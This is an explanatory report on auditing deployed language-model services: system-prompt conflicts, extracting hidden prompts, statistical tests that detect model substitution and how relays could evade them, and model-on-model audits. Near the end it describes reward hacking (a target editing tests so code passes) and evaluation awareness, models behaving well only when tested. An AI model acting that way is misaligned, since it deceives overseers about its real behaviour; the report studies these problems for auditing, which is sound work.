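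An auditor who has the prompt's text can look for conflicting instructions. Mason divided Claude Code's prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each by subject and as a command, a prohibition, advice or information. He applied five rules to pairs of blocks, looking for contradictions, overlapping instructions, unclear priorities, unstated dependencies and word-for-word repetition. Checking every pair under every rule would have taken about 15,680 comparisons ($56^2 \times 5$). Skipping unrelated pairs reduced this to between 100 and 200.

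He found 21 problems, including four direct contradictions. The general instructions told the agent to "ALWAYS" use TodoWrite, its to-do list tool, while the instructions for committing code and proposing changes told it "NEVER" to use it. Another 13 were overlaps, such as a rule to read a file before editing it, which appeared in three places with slightly different wording. The three versions agreed, but an engineer who edited one could easily forget the others.

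A second method found more problems but on weaker evidence. Mason gave the prompts to a series of language models, showing each one the earlier findings and asking it for new ones. This produced 152 findings across the three agents and cost 27 cents in total. One of the more useful findings concerned Gemini CLI, which summarises long conversations to save space. The summary's fixed format had no field for preferences that users had asked the agent to remember, so summarising was certain to drop them. Google had separately fixed a related bug in the summarising code but left the format unchanged.

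In October 2026 Mason corrected his paper's account of how far anyone had checked these findings. He had not recorded a human verdict on each one, and the models could not confirm each other's findings because he had told them not to repeat any. The 152 findings are best treated as leads. The 21 problems are more reliable because Mason labelled them by hand, although no second person has done so. All of these results come from analyzing text, so to find out whether the TodoWrite contradiction matters, an auditor would have to ask the live agent several times to commit some code and count how often it opens the to-do list.

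A capture also has gaps, some of which arise because the auditor saves too little. Between versions 2.1.50 and 2.1.71 of Claude Code, Anthropic moved tool definitions out of the prompt into a separate part of the request, and their share of the prompt fell from 35% to 13%. An auditor who saved only the system prompt would have missed the definitions that had moved. Willison (2026) reports in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* that Codex CLI has a feature that keeps the agent working towards a goal, apparently by inserting further prompts at the end of a turn. A capture of only the first request would miss those prompts. The auditor can't close other gaps, because the proxy logs nothing that happens on the provider's servers. Memory appears in the log only if the client stores it and sends it. If a chat app's prompt is on the provider's servers, the proxy captures little beyond the user's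 own messages.

### Inferring it from outside

An auditor without any of these options can ask the model. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, asked Claude for an exact copy of its tool descriptions, which Anthropic had not published, and got a list of 23 named tools, including a weather service and a search of the user's past conversations. The auditor can check parts of such a list by using the tools. If Claude returns today's weather, for example, it has some source of current weather data. The wording of the descriptions is much harder to check, and a model can invent instructions, as may have happened with the "STRICT REFUSAL" rule described earlier.

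Refusals to reveal a prompt are ambiguous too. In July 2025, a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy would not show its system prompt, and it looked as if xAI had started hiding it. Willison later added two other explanations, but could not tell which was right. The website might have failed to display text containing certain tags, or the fragments that did appear might have come from web searches that found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt.

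Some evidence about the configuration doesn't depend on what the model says about itself. Response metadata may identify the model that produced a reply or show that a filter caused a refusal, and the billed input token count can reveal that there is a hidden prompt. None of these signals provides the prompt's text or the router's rules.

### An example record

Suppose an auditor spends four days testing the pharmacy's assistant. The record below uses invented values to describe the system before and after the testing. It includes hashes, which are short strings that a standard procedure computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice any edit changes it. Real hashes are longer than the ones shown here.

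| Field | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Time (UTC) | November 2, 2026, 09:00 | November 6, 2026, 17:00 |
| Endpoint and region | Provider's own API, EU | Same |
| Account type | Ordinary business account, no vetting | Same |
| User memory | New customer profile, no history | Same profile, history cleared |
| Name in the request | `model-x` (an alias) | `model-x` |
| Snapshot behind the alias | `model-x-20260914` | `model-x-20260914` |
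| Hash of the pharmacy's system prompt | `7c1e90` | `7c1e90` |
| Hash of the tool definitions | `b2044f` | `e91a3d` |
| Settings | Temperature 0, limit of 1,000 tokens | Same |
| Filter state (20 harmless medical questions) | None refused | 9 refused, all labelled "bio" |
| Provider's own prompt, routing, precision | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The model snapshot and the pharmacy's prompt haven't changed, but the tool definitions have. A hash shows that the definitions changed but not how, so the auditor also needs to keep the full text. Comparing the old and new versions might reveal one new sentence in the order lookup tool's description, instructing the model to confirm the customer's date of birth first. If the auditor's software logged the hash with every request, the auditor can also find when the edit happened and analyse the results before and after it separately.

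The filter row is harder to interpret. All nine changes went from an answer to a refusal. If refusals came and went at random, all nine changes would go in the same direction in only one comparison out of 256, since $2 \times (1/2)^9 = 1/256$. Something has probably changed on the provider's side, even though the snapshot has not. The provider may have retrained its classifier or tightened its checks on this account after four days of alarming questions. Sending only the 20 harmless questions from a second account would help distinguish these explanations.

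Matching records would not prove that nothing changed between them. Two records taken four days apart could miss a problem like Grok's in July 2025, which lasted 16 hours, so it is safer to repeat the checks throughout the test. Text that changes by design causes false alarms. Anthropic's published prompt for Fable 5.1 has a placeholder for the current date and time, and a hash of the completed text would differ for every new value. The auditor can prevent this by replacing such values with a fixed marker before computing the hash. A hash of the finished record can also reveal later edits to it.

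### Connecting the record to a published evaluation

The record identifies the system the auditor tested, but establishing whether the provider's published safety results describe the same system requires a chain of custody. The ICML review found no complete chain, and Abraham and Bucknall looked more closely at where the links are missing.

Their study covers nine providers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate). They set 29 questions in advance on topics such as version names, changelogs and safety evaluations, plus four for hosts only. They answered the questions using public documents and ordinary API access, and saved a source, an access date and a quotation for each score. The providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, ranging from 8 for Meta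 to 23 for OpenAI.

| What the company does | Number |
|---|---|
| Gives its models versioned or dated names | 9 of 9 providers |
| Documents a name that customers can pin to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider link a reply to the evaluation of the model that gave it | 0 of 9 |
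| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| Discloses which snapshot is behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 with a chatbot |

Six of the nine companies documented substantial new evaluations for major releases, and six compared the safety of successive versions, so the low numbers do not reflect a lack of safety testing. The companies mostly leave out an identifier that connects the results to a model that customers can call.

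OpenAI has published plenty of documentation for GPT-5, but it doesn't link the model an auditor can test to the model that was evaluated. An auditor can send a request to `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, a dated snapshot in OpenAI's API. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores by category for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, but does not say which dated snapshot either label refers to. If the auditor's scores are lower than those in the card, the model may have changed since the evaluation, or the auditor may have tested a different one. OpenAI's usage policies don't help, since they apply to the whole service and not to a particular snapshot.

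Anthropic is the only provider that names what it evaluated, and it gets only partial credit. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, but some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest among several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. These figures are suitable for a cautious estimate of what the model could do, but an auditor should not expect to reproduce them on the public endpoint.

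How much the "0 of 9" result means depends on how strictly one reads the question. Under the scoring notes, an outsider only needs to be able to connect the model in the API to a specific published evaluation. Opus 4.7 seems to come close, given its fixed model ID and the statement in its system card. Elsewhere in the paper, Abraham and Bucknall set a stricter requirement, a way to verify that the weights, prompt and classifiers in service are the ones the provider evaluated. No provider offers that, and the model name in a reply is only the provider's own statement.

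Hosts can also retire the same model on different dates. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while AWS Bedrock listed it until September 10, 143 days later. Cohere withdrew one of its models in September 2025, and Bedrock kept it until August 2026. Bedrock customers could therefore be using a model that its developer no longer offered. Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts to disclose the numerical precision of individual models.

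Replicate shows that a provider can tie a name to a fixed version. It identifies each version of a deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available through its API, so an evaluator who records the hash can later request the identical version. The evaluator still relies on Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies. Hashing one packaged model is also easier than hashing a service like ChatGPT, with its routers, filters and changing prompts, but the provider of such a service could start by publishing the hashes of the parts it controls.

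One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies independently, so the study doesn't measure how often two raters would agree. This matters less for the zeros, because the researchers searched for counterexamples to every zero that held across the whole sample. A count such as five of nine depends more on one person's judgement. The scores also measure what companies disclose, so a provider that keeps excellent internal records but publishes none of them would score badly.

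### When a change should count

Even a complete record does not determine which changes are big enough to require disclosure or a new evaluation. According to Abraham and Bucknall, current rules refer to "material" or "substantial" changes but rarely set a threshold for either. They propose three triggers instead.

A capability trigger requires the provider to fully re-evaluate a model when its score on a set of benchmarks moves beyond a threshold, its refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts change significantly, or it gains a new dangerous ability. A drift trigger requires the provider to update its documentation when replies to a large set of prompts shift measurably under an unchanged model name. A component trigger requires the provider to log, within a fixed period, any change to a part such as the system prompt, a classifier, the routing or the tools, even if the change has no measurable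 effect.

The component trigger would have covered the length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt in April 2026. A capability trigger probably would not have, because Anthropic's internal tests had shown no loss. The routing fault of August 2025 would have been harder to catch. Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers by accident, so there was no decision to log, and the share of misrouted requests was at first so small that a drift test might have missed the fault too.

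Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations, and they leave open which behaviours matter and how much drift is too much. Providers would also have an incentive to keep behaviour steady on any fixed set of prompts while letting it drift elsewhere. Rotating the prompts, or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret, would reduce this problem but not remove it. The triggers are also a poor fit for open-weight models, which other companies can modify after release.

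A component trigger is also hard to enforce, because it relies on the provider to report its own changes, and an outsider who can't see the router can't notice a missing entry. But anyone with access to the endpoint can check for drift by sending the same prompts again and comparing the replies.

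## Statistical tests of what an endpoint is serving

Because of random sampling, two replies to the same prompt usually differ even when the model hasn't changed. A single different answer to an old prompt is therefore very weak evidence of a change. The auditor needs many replies and a rule for deciding when two sets of replies differ by more than chance would explain.

Statisticians call this a two-sample problem. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, framed the checking of language model endpoints in this way, and later tests build on their version. The auditor chooses a set of prompts and collects replies from a trusted reference, such as the published weights running on the auditor's own machine, and from the endpoint under test. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the reference answers prompt $x$ with reply $y$, and let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the same probability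 for the endpoint. The null hypothesis is that the two are equal for every prompt in the set and every reply:

$$H_0: P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x).$$

The test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a level fixed in advance, often 0.05. This level is the false-positive rate, so an auditor who tests 100 honest endpoints at 0.05 should expect to wrongly accuse about five. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when $P$ and $Q$ differ. Power grows with the size of the difference and the number of replies, so an endpoint that differs may pass only because the auditor collected too few replies.

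### Measuring the distance between two sets of replies

Gao and colleagues measure the difference with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two replies are. For a single prompt, with $y, y'$ drawn from the reference and $z, z'$ from the endpoint,

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)].$$

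The first two terms are the average similarity within each source, and the last is twice the average similarity between the two sources. If both sources behave alike, the terms cancel. With several prompts, the auditor compares only replies to the same prompt and averages the results.

The kernel that worked best simply counts the positions at which two replies have the same token:

$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\},$$

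where $L$ is the maximum length and a filler token pads shorter replies. A stricter kernel, which counts only identical replies, could in theory detect any difference at all, but a small sample of long replies may contain no two that are identical.

In an invented example of the calculation, the auditor asks how to take a medicine and gets three replies from each source, each three words long.

| Reference | Endpoint |
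|---|---|
| with food daily | after meals daily |
| with food twice | after meals twice |
| with water daily | after food daily |

Within the reference, the three pairs share 2, 2 and 1 words in the same position, an average of 5/3. The endpoint's replies happen to give the same average. The nine pairs that cross the columns share only 7 words in total, an average of 7/9. The estimate is therefore

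$$\frac{5}{3} + \frac{5}{3} - 2 \times \frac{7}{9} = \frac{16}{9} \approx 1.78.$$

To find out whether 1.78 is large, the auditor can use a permutation test. If the null hypothesis is true, it makes no difference which source a reply came from, so the auditor can recalculate the estimate for each of the ten ways to divide the six replies into two groups of three. The real division gives the highest of the ten values, and the next highest is 0.67, so the p-value is 1/10.

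The auditor can't reject at 0.05, even though every reference reply starts with "with" and every endpoint reply starts with "after", because three replies from each source can't give a p-value below 0.1. Four from each could be divided in 35 ways, which would allow a p-value as low as 1/35, or about 0.03. Real tests use hundreds of replies and a random selection of shuffles.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, in five languages, for up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten replies per passage, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that were quantized or carried a watermark (a statistical mark hidden in the choice of tokens). It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected further training more than half the time after only 42 steps, even when the model was trained on code and tested on Wikipedia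 text.

They then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They compared each endpoint with both full-precision and 16-bit references and rejected it only if it differed from both, to avoid penalising a company for using an accepted precision. They set the false-positive rate at 1%, repeated each test ten times and flagged an endpoint if at least half of the tests rejected it. The tests flagged 11 endpoints, while chance alone would have produced fewer than one false positive. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine companies, and its endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses the connection and adds that no company saw the results before publication.

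Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. Its replies were less varied than the reference's, which a change in the sampling settings could also cause, so Perplexity had not necessarily swapped the model.

### Ranking one reply against a hundred

Customers rarely send the same prompt ten times, so a dishonest host could watch for it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that sends each prompt only once. It uses 100 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations so that the requests will look like ordinary traffic.

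For each prompt, the auditor gets one reply from the endpoint and 100 from a local copy of the model. The local copy also supplies a score for every reply. At each position in the reply, it ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear. A predictable reply has a low score. The auditor then calculates where the endpoint's reply falls among the 100 local ones:

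$$r_i = \frac{1}{100}\left(\#\{j : s_i > s_{ij}\} + U_i\,\#\{j : s_i = s_{ij}\}\right),$$

where $s_i$ is the score of the endpoint's reply to prompt $i$, $s_{ij}$ is the score of the $j$th local reply, and $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. A reply that scores higher than 62 local replies and ties with none gets a rank of 0.62.

If the endpoint runs the same model, its ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about ten of the 100 in each tenth. If it runs a version that picks unlikely tokens too often, the ranks bunch towards 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures the departure from an even spread. It sorts the 100 ranks from lowest to highest, so that $r_{(k)}$ is the $k$th lowest, and adds up their squared distances from the evenly spaced points 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995:

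$$W = \frac{1}{1200} + \sum_{k=1}^{100}\left(r_{(k)} - \frac{k - 0.5}{100}\right)^2.$$

Zhu and colleagues simulated hosts that sent between 0% and 100% of their requests to a substitute, and averaged each test's power over that range. A perfect test would score 1, and a test that rejected 5% of endpoints at random would score 0.05. The rank test scored 0.39 against a 4-bit version of Gemma 2 9B, and the MMD test scored 0.21. The rank test scored 0.049 against 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, no better than chance. It did much better at detecting hidden system prompts meant to switch off a model's refusals, scoring 0.86 to 0.90.

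The rank test needs a local copy of the model, so it is limited to models with published weights. Zhu and colleagues did not try it against a host that knows how the test works. Such a host could route any prompt likely to produce an odd rank to the genuine model.

### Why an honest endpoint can fail

A small formatting difference can make a test on text reject an endpoint. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the MMD test rejected Hugging Face's Mistral endpoint in every trial, while the rank test rejected it in only 19%. The endpoint was omitting the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character one place to the left, out of line with the reference. When the researchers restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

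A hidden system prompt can do the same thing on a larger scale. Suppose a host serves the genuine model but adds an instruction to be polite and direct. The reply "with food daily" might become "Take with food", which has no word in the same position as the original. The advice and the weights are the same, but the similarity score drops from 3 to 0.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in five small open models by changing only the system message and keeping the weights and sampling settings the same. The table gives the number of models that each test wrongly reported as different. The last column is for the paper's own test, which compares the model's choice of tools.

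| System message | MMD test | Rank test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blank space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Whether these are errors depends on what the auditor wants to know. A hidden prompt changes the distribution of replies, so a test that detects one correctly rejects the null hypothesis as Gao and colleagues stated it. The only error would be to conclude that the host swapped the model. Zhu and colleagues count detecting a hidden jailbreak prompt as a success, while Wang and colleagues count detecting a harmless hidden prompt as a false alarm. A customer who suspects that the host substituted a cheaper model needs a test that hidden prompts don't affect. A safety auditor may want to detect both kinds of change, since an added instruction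 can change what the system refuses.

### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

The problem of false alarms is worst for relays, businesses that resell access to other companies' models. A relay can charge for an expensive model and forward the request to a cheap one, but it may also have innocent reasons to add a prompt or change a setting. *KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) looks for questions whose answers survive such changes. Almost every model knows common facts, and a model asked about very obscure ones gives a different guess each time. The useful questions fall between these extremes, where one model consistently gives the same answer, whether or not it is correct, and other models answer differently.

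The procedure has three stages.

1. **Finding the questions.** The auditor asks the reference model to propose obscure numerical facts in 15 fields, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. The auditor then asks for each value several times under different settings and keeps the question only if the answers agree, within a tolerance such as 3 °C. Optionally, the auditor first drops questions that a small, cheap model answers in the same way.
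2. **Measuring the reference's own inconsistency.** The auditor asks the reference all the surviving questions again and counts the answers that no longer match. From this count the auditor calculates $p_0$, a cautious upper limit on how often the reference disagrees with itself (the 99% Clopper–Pearson bound).
3. **Testing the endpoint.** The auditor sends the questions to the relay and counts the mismatches. If the relay gives $n$ usable answers and $k$ of them don't match, the p-value is the probability of at least $k$ mismatches in $n$ trials when each has probability $p_0$.

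The test for Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had 224 questions, and the model disagreed with itself on about three of them (1.3%). The upper limit $p_0$ is then about 4.4%. The test flags an endpoint that answers all 224 questions only if there are at least 16 mismatches (7%).

Fang and colleagues tried the method on 16 commercial models, using between 105 and 681 questions for each, sent in batches of up to ten. The test caught all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price range, and it raised no false alarms in 16 trials with the genuine model. It caught 72 of 85 substitutions by a model in a higher price range, because a stronger model can recall many of the same facts as a weaker one. In September 2026 they prepared fresh questions for 28 models and again had no false alarms. The 44 trials together are still compatible with a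 true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

They also tested five models under six combinations of role prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents. KBF detected all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 trials of genuine models. The MMD test also detected all 60, but it rejected the genuine model in 29 of 30 trials. The researchers also ran KBF on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 inside the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, with each agent's own long system prompt in place, and it accepted the genuine model in all four set-ups. KBF failed in some harsher conditions. For example, when a system prompt told Kimi K2 to give approximate answers, the mismatch rate rose to 20% and the test rejected the genuine model.

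On six relay platforms, KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints as inconsistent with their reference. Six of the seven were advertised as Claude models, the most expensive in the sample, and the seventh as GLM-4.7. On one platform, the supposed Claude Opus 4.6 gave mismatched answers to 47.9% of the questions, compared with 4.3% for the reference. Two of the other flagged endpoints were close to the threshold. On seven platforms that sold Claude at both a low and a higher price, the cheap versions had an average mismatch rate of about 16%, and the more expensive ones 5% to 8%. One would expect this pattern if some relays substituted models to cut costs, but Fang and colleagues say the causes need independent evidence.

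The test's tolerance also makes it miss small changes. It accepted all nine endpoints that served 4-bit or 8-bit versions of GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Fang and colleagues consider this a strength, because a relay may not know what precision its supplier uses. An auditor who wants to detect quantization would need a more sensitive test, such as comparing answers question by question, which distinguished four of the nine endpoints from the reference.

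### Which tool the model picks

AgentProv is meant for endpoints that serve AI agents. Some of these return only a tool call, so a text-based test has nothing to compare. AgentProv instead offers the model several tools that do the same job and records which one it chooses. In one test, the request is to schedule a team meeting, and the model can call `create_event`, `schedule_meeting`, `add_event` or `book_calendar_event`. The tools have identical descriptions and appear in a random order each time, but models still show steady preferences. Wang and colleagues attribute these preferences to the models' training in tool use.

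A full test has 20 such situations with 50 requests each, or 1,000 requests, and costs less than a dollar at typical prices. The auditor turns the choices into proportions and adds up the squared differences between the two sources:

$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{20} \lVert \varphi^{R}_k - \varphi^{S}_k \rVert^2,$$

where $\varphi^{R}_k$ and $\varphi^{S}_k$ list the proportions for situation $k$ at the reference and the suspect endpoint. Suppose that the reference chooses three of the calendar tools in 60%, 30% and 10% of cases, and the endpoint chooses them in 20%, 60% and 20%. This situation contributes $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.26$, apart from a constant scaling factor. The auditor gets the p-value by shuffling the replies within each situation, as in the MMD test.

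Wang and colleagues ran the test on all 630 pairs of 36 open models. It distinguished every pair and never rejected a model compared with itself. But a system prompt from an agent framework, which told the model how to format its tool calls, caused false alarms for two of six models. The test accepted a 4-bit quantized version of Qwen2.5 7B and rejected one of Llama 3.1 8B.

Wang and colleagues then tested nine endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts. AgentProv accepted seven, the rank test accepted two, and the MMD test accepted one. Nobody outside the hosts knows what the nine endpoints were running, so these counts alone can't show which test was right.

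### Counting the tokens on the bill

To help interpret the disagreement, Wang and colleagues used a number that the endpoint returns with each reply. Hosts charge by the token, so they report how many prompt tokens they processed. For an open model, the auditor has the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and can work out how many tokens the message should contain. With invented numbers:

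| Message | Auditor's count | Billed count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short question | 14 | 39 | 25 |
| A paragraph | 60 | 85 | 25 |
| A full page | 540 | 565 | 25 |

The difference stays at 25 however long the message is, so the host is probably adding the same 25 tokens to every request. If the difference grew with the length of the message, that would suggest the host was using a different tokenizer, and perhaps a different model. If the count changed between identical requests, the requests might be going to hosts with different set-ups.

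Wang and colleagues scanned 75 endpoints for open models on OpenRouter. About 44% deviated from the model's official prompt format, and nine billed a constant number of extra tokens. The largest addition was 25 tokens, for Llama 3.2 3B. Five of the nine added only one token, which is more likely a formatting quirk than an instruction. The extra token count cannot be used to identify the added text or the model that read it, and it is reliable only if the host reports its count honestly.

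Five of the nine endpoints in the comparison showed extra tokens. The MMD test rejected all five, while AgentProv rejected only the one with 25 extra tokens. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the text tests were reacting to hidden prompts. But the MMD test also rejected three of the four endpoints with no extra tokens, where added text can't be the reason. The controlled experiment with the five small models is much better evidence that hidden prompts affect the text tests.

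### Picking a letter, a number or a colour

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a cheaper test for relays. The auditor asks the model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and the items they pick most often differ from model to model. The test uses five of these prompts, two in Chinese and three in English. The auditor collects 1,000 answers to each prompt from the reference and can reuse them in many audits. Each audit then takes 250 requests to the relay, 50 for each prompt.

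For each prompt, a chi-squared test compares how often the two sources chose each option and gives a p-value $p_j$. The Cauchy combination test merges the five p-values:

$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(T).$$

This formula gives a lot of weight to one very small p-value. If four of five prompts have p-values of 0.5, each contributes zero. If the fifth has a p-value of 0.001, it contributes about 318, so $T$ is about 64 and the combined p-value is 0.005, which leads the auditor to reject because of that one prompt.

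The researchers tried all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another, with 1,000 audits for each. Even for the hardest pair, in which Tencent's Hy3 stood in for GLM-5.3, the average p-value was about 0.005. For the four models in their cost analysis, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. The auditor can also use the stored answers to help identify the substitute, by calculating which known model, or mixture of that model and the genuine one, would be most likely to give the relay's answers. So far this has worked in simulations based on stored answers, and the substitute has to be one of the models on file.

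The test's weakness is its sensitivity to prompts and sampling settings. Miao and colleagues took four models, changed only the prompt or the sampling settings, and ran 100 audits for each change. Small changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, led the test to reject the unchanged Claude Sonnet 5.5 in up to 31% of audits. Asking for lower-case or JSON answers led it to reject the unchanged DeepSeek model in at least 99% of audits. A relay that adds a style instruction for legitimate reasons would probably fail, so a rejection from this test is a much weaker sign of fraud than one from KBF.

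### Finding the cause of a mismatch

None of these tests identifies the cause of a mismatch. The relay may have different weights, a hidden prompt, other sampling settings, a retrieval system or extra tools. Miao and colleagues say their test can't separate these explanations. A relay that secretly adds web search to the genuine model could fail KBF because it gets the obscure facts right.

Wang and colleagues advise auditors to read a rejection alongside the host's documentation, the token count and the situations that contributed most to the result. For example, all three tests rejected two of the OpenRouter endpoints they examined, Mistral Nemo and Llama 3.2 3B. Mistral Nemo's token count was normal, so an added prompt is unlikely, which leaves the weights, their precision or the sampling settings as possible causes. Llama 3.2 3B's bill included 25 extra tokens, so added text might fully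 explain its rejection.

The reference must also have the same configuration as the system under test, including its prompt and tools. If an auditor compared the pharmacy's assistant with a bare copy of its model, the test would reject because of the pharmacy's own prompt, and the auditor couldn't tell whether anything else differed.

### Models with only one source

The published weights of an open model are an independent reference, but the best available reference for a closed model is the provider's own API. That is enough to check a reseller. Wang and colleagues used AgentProv to compare nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with OpenAI's own endpoints and found no difference in any of them. But it does not help an auditor check OpenAI itself, and Wang and colleagues accept that their test does not apply to a closed model without a trusted reference.

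Gao and colleagues suggest comparing the API's current outputs with an earlier sample from the same API. This can show that the service has changed since the auditor began watching it, but not that it ever matched the model in the provider's published safety evaluation. A version name doesn't prove this match either. Attestation, a signed statement from secure hardware about what it is running, requires the provider's cooperation.

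The official API that an auditor uses as a reference can also change over time. Fang and colleagues retested their 16 models for several months. All were stable after seven weeks, but by the ninth week one large Qwen model's disagreement with its stored answers had risen from 1.7% to 7.8%, and they found the same shift on the official API. After 179 days, GLM-5's disagreement had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. An auditor relying on old stored answers could have accused an honest reseller of GLM-5 of fraud. Asking the official API the same questions on the day of the audit would prevent this.

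### Relays that recognise the test

A dishonest relay can try to pass the audit by recognising the test prompts and sending only those to the genuine model. A published set of five questions about letters and colours is easy to recognise. The Cauchy formula helps if the relay misses one of the five, but Miao and colleagues leave the case where it recognises all five to future work.

To make an audit harder to recognise, Zhu and colleagues use prompts from real conversations and send each one once. Fang and colleagues generate new questions for each reference and can disguise them. In one version, a cheap model rewrote the questions in natural language, and the auditor sent them one at a time without formatting instructions. This version still caught all ten substitutions in a trial with five models, with no false alarms. But Fang and colleagues state that KBF offers no security against a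 relay that can detect its questions perfectly.

Wang and colleagues recommend keeping some test situations private and replacing them often. To test this against a relay that trains its substitute to imitate the genuine model, they trained Qwen2.5 1.5B to copy the tool choices of the 7B version in 48 situations. The imitation passed on those 48 but failed on 12 new ones (p = 0.013). This was only one pair of small models, and a relay with more money could train on far more situations. Telling the substitute in its system prompt which model to imitate, even with examples, failed in both cases they tried.

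A relay can also send a random share of all requests to the substitute, so that it doesn't have to recognise which ones are tests. When GPT-4o mini stood in for GPT-4o, AgentProv rejected the endpoint with 60% of requests going to the substitute, but accepted it at 50%. Fang and colleagues studied the same tactic by replaying stored answers. With two rounds of questions, KBF caught 95% of relays once a much cheaper substitute handled between 15% and 34% of requests, depending on the models, or between 22% and 55% for a substitute of the same class. A relay can still cheat below these levels, but it has to pay for the genuine model most of the time.

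Disguising prompts does not help if the relay can identify an auditor's account, because it can then send every request from that account to the genuine model.

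## Running an audit with the real system prompt and tool definitions

An endpoint can serve exactly the advertised model and still behave badly, so an auditor has to test its behavior by giving it tasks. Testing an AI agent requires long conversations with many tool calls, and a person can write only a limited number of these by hand. Auditors therefore increasingly use one language model to test another.

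### One model auditing another

Petri is a common tool for these audits. Anthropic released it as open-source software in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic later handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, to keep Petri independent of any AI company.

A Petri audit involves three models. The target is the model under test. The auditor model writes the system prompt, invents the tools, sends the user's messages and makes up the result of each tool call. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on traits such as deception and cooperation with misuse.

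The human auditor supplies a seed instruction that briefly describes the scenario. In one seed, the auditor model sets up the target as a coding assistant, gives it a test that no correct code could pass, and asks it to fix the code without changing the tests. If the target changes the test anyway, it is reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without doing it.

If the target refuses, or says that the conversation looks like a test, the auditor model can return to an earlier point and try something else. This makes the results harder to count, because the target may mention a test in one branch but not in another. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports separate figures for the last branch, for any branch and for the average over branches.

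### How a target recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can ruin an audit because a model that behaves well only during tests will look safer than it is. Models often say they suspect a test. In AISI's scenarios, where the target worked as a research assistant inside an AI company, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it.

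An invented environment supplies many of the clues. Souly and colleagues found that auditor models could create suspiciously convenient tools, return obviously fake tool results and write messages unlike a real user's. For example, a real order lookup at the pharmacy might return a long record full of internal codes and empty fields, while an auditor model with no example to copy might return only "shipped". The auditor might also give the assistant a tool for overriding prescription limits, which no pharmacy would do.

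Other clues come from the task. A coding assistant seldom gets a chance to sabotage the training of its own replacement, and adding realistic detail doesn't make that situation ordinary. Souly and colleagues call awareness from such clues task-driven, and awareness from prompts, tools and user messages environment-driven. They think some task-driven awareness is unavoidable. It also matters less if the same tasks come up in real use, because the model would presumably become suspicious there too.

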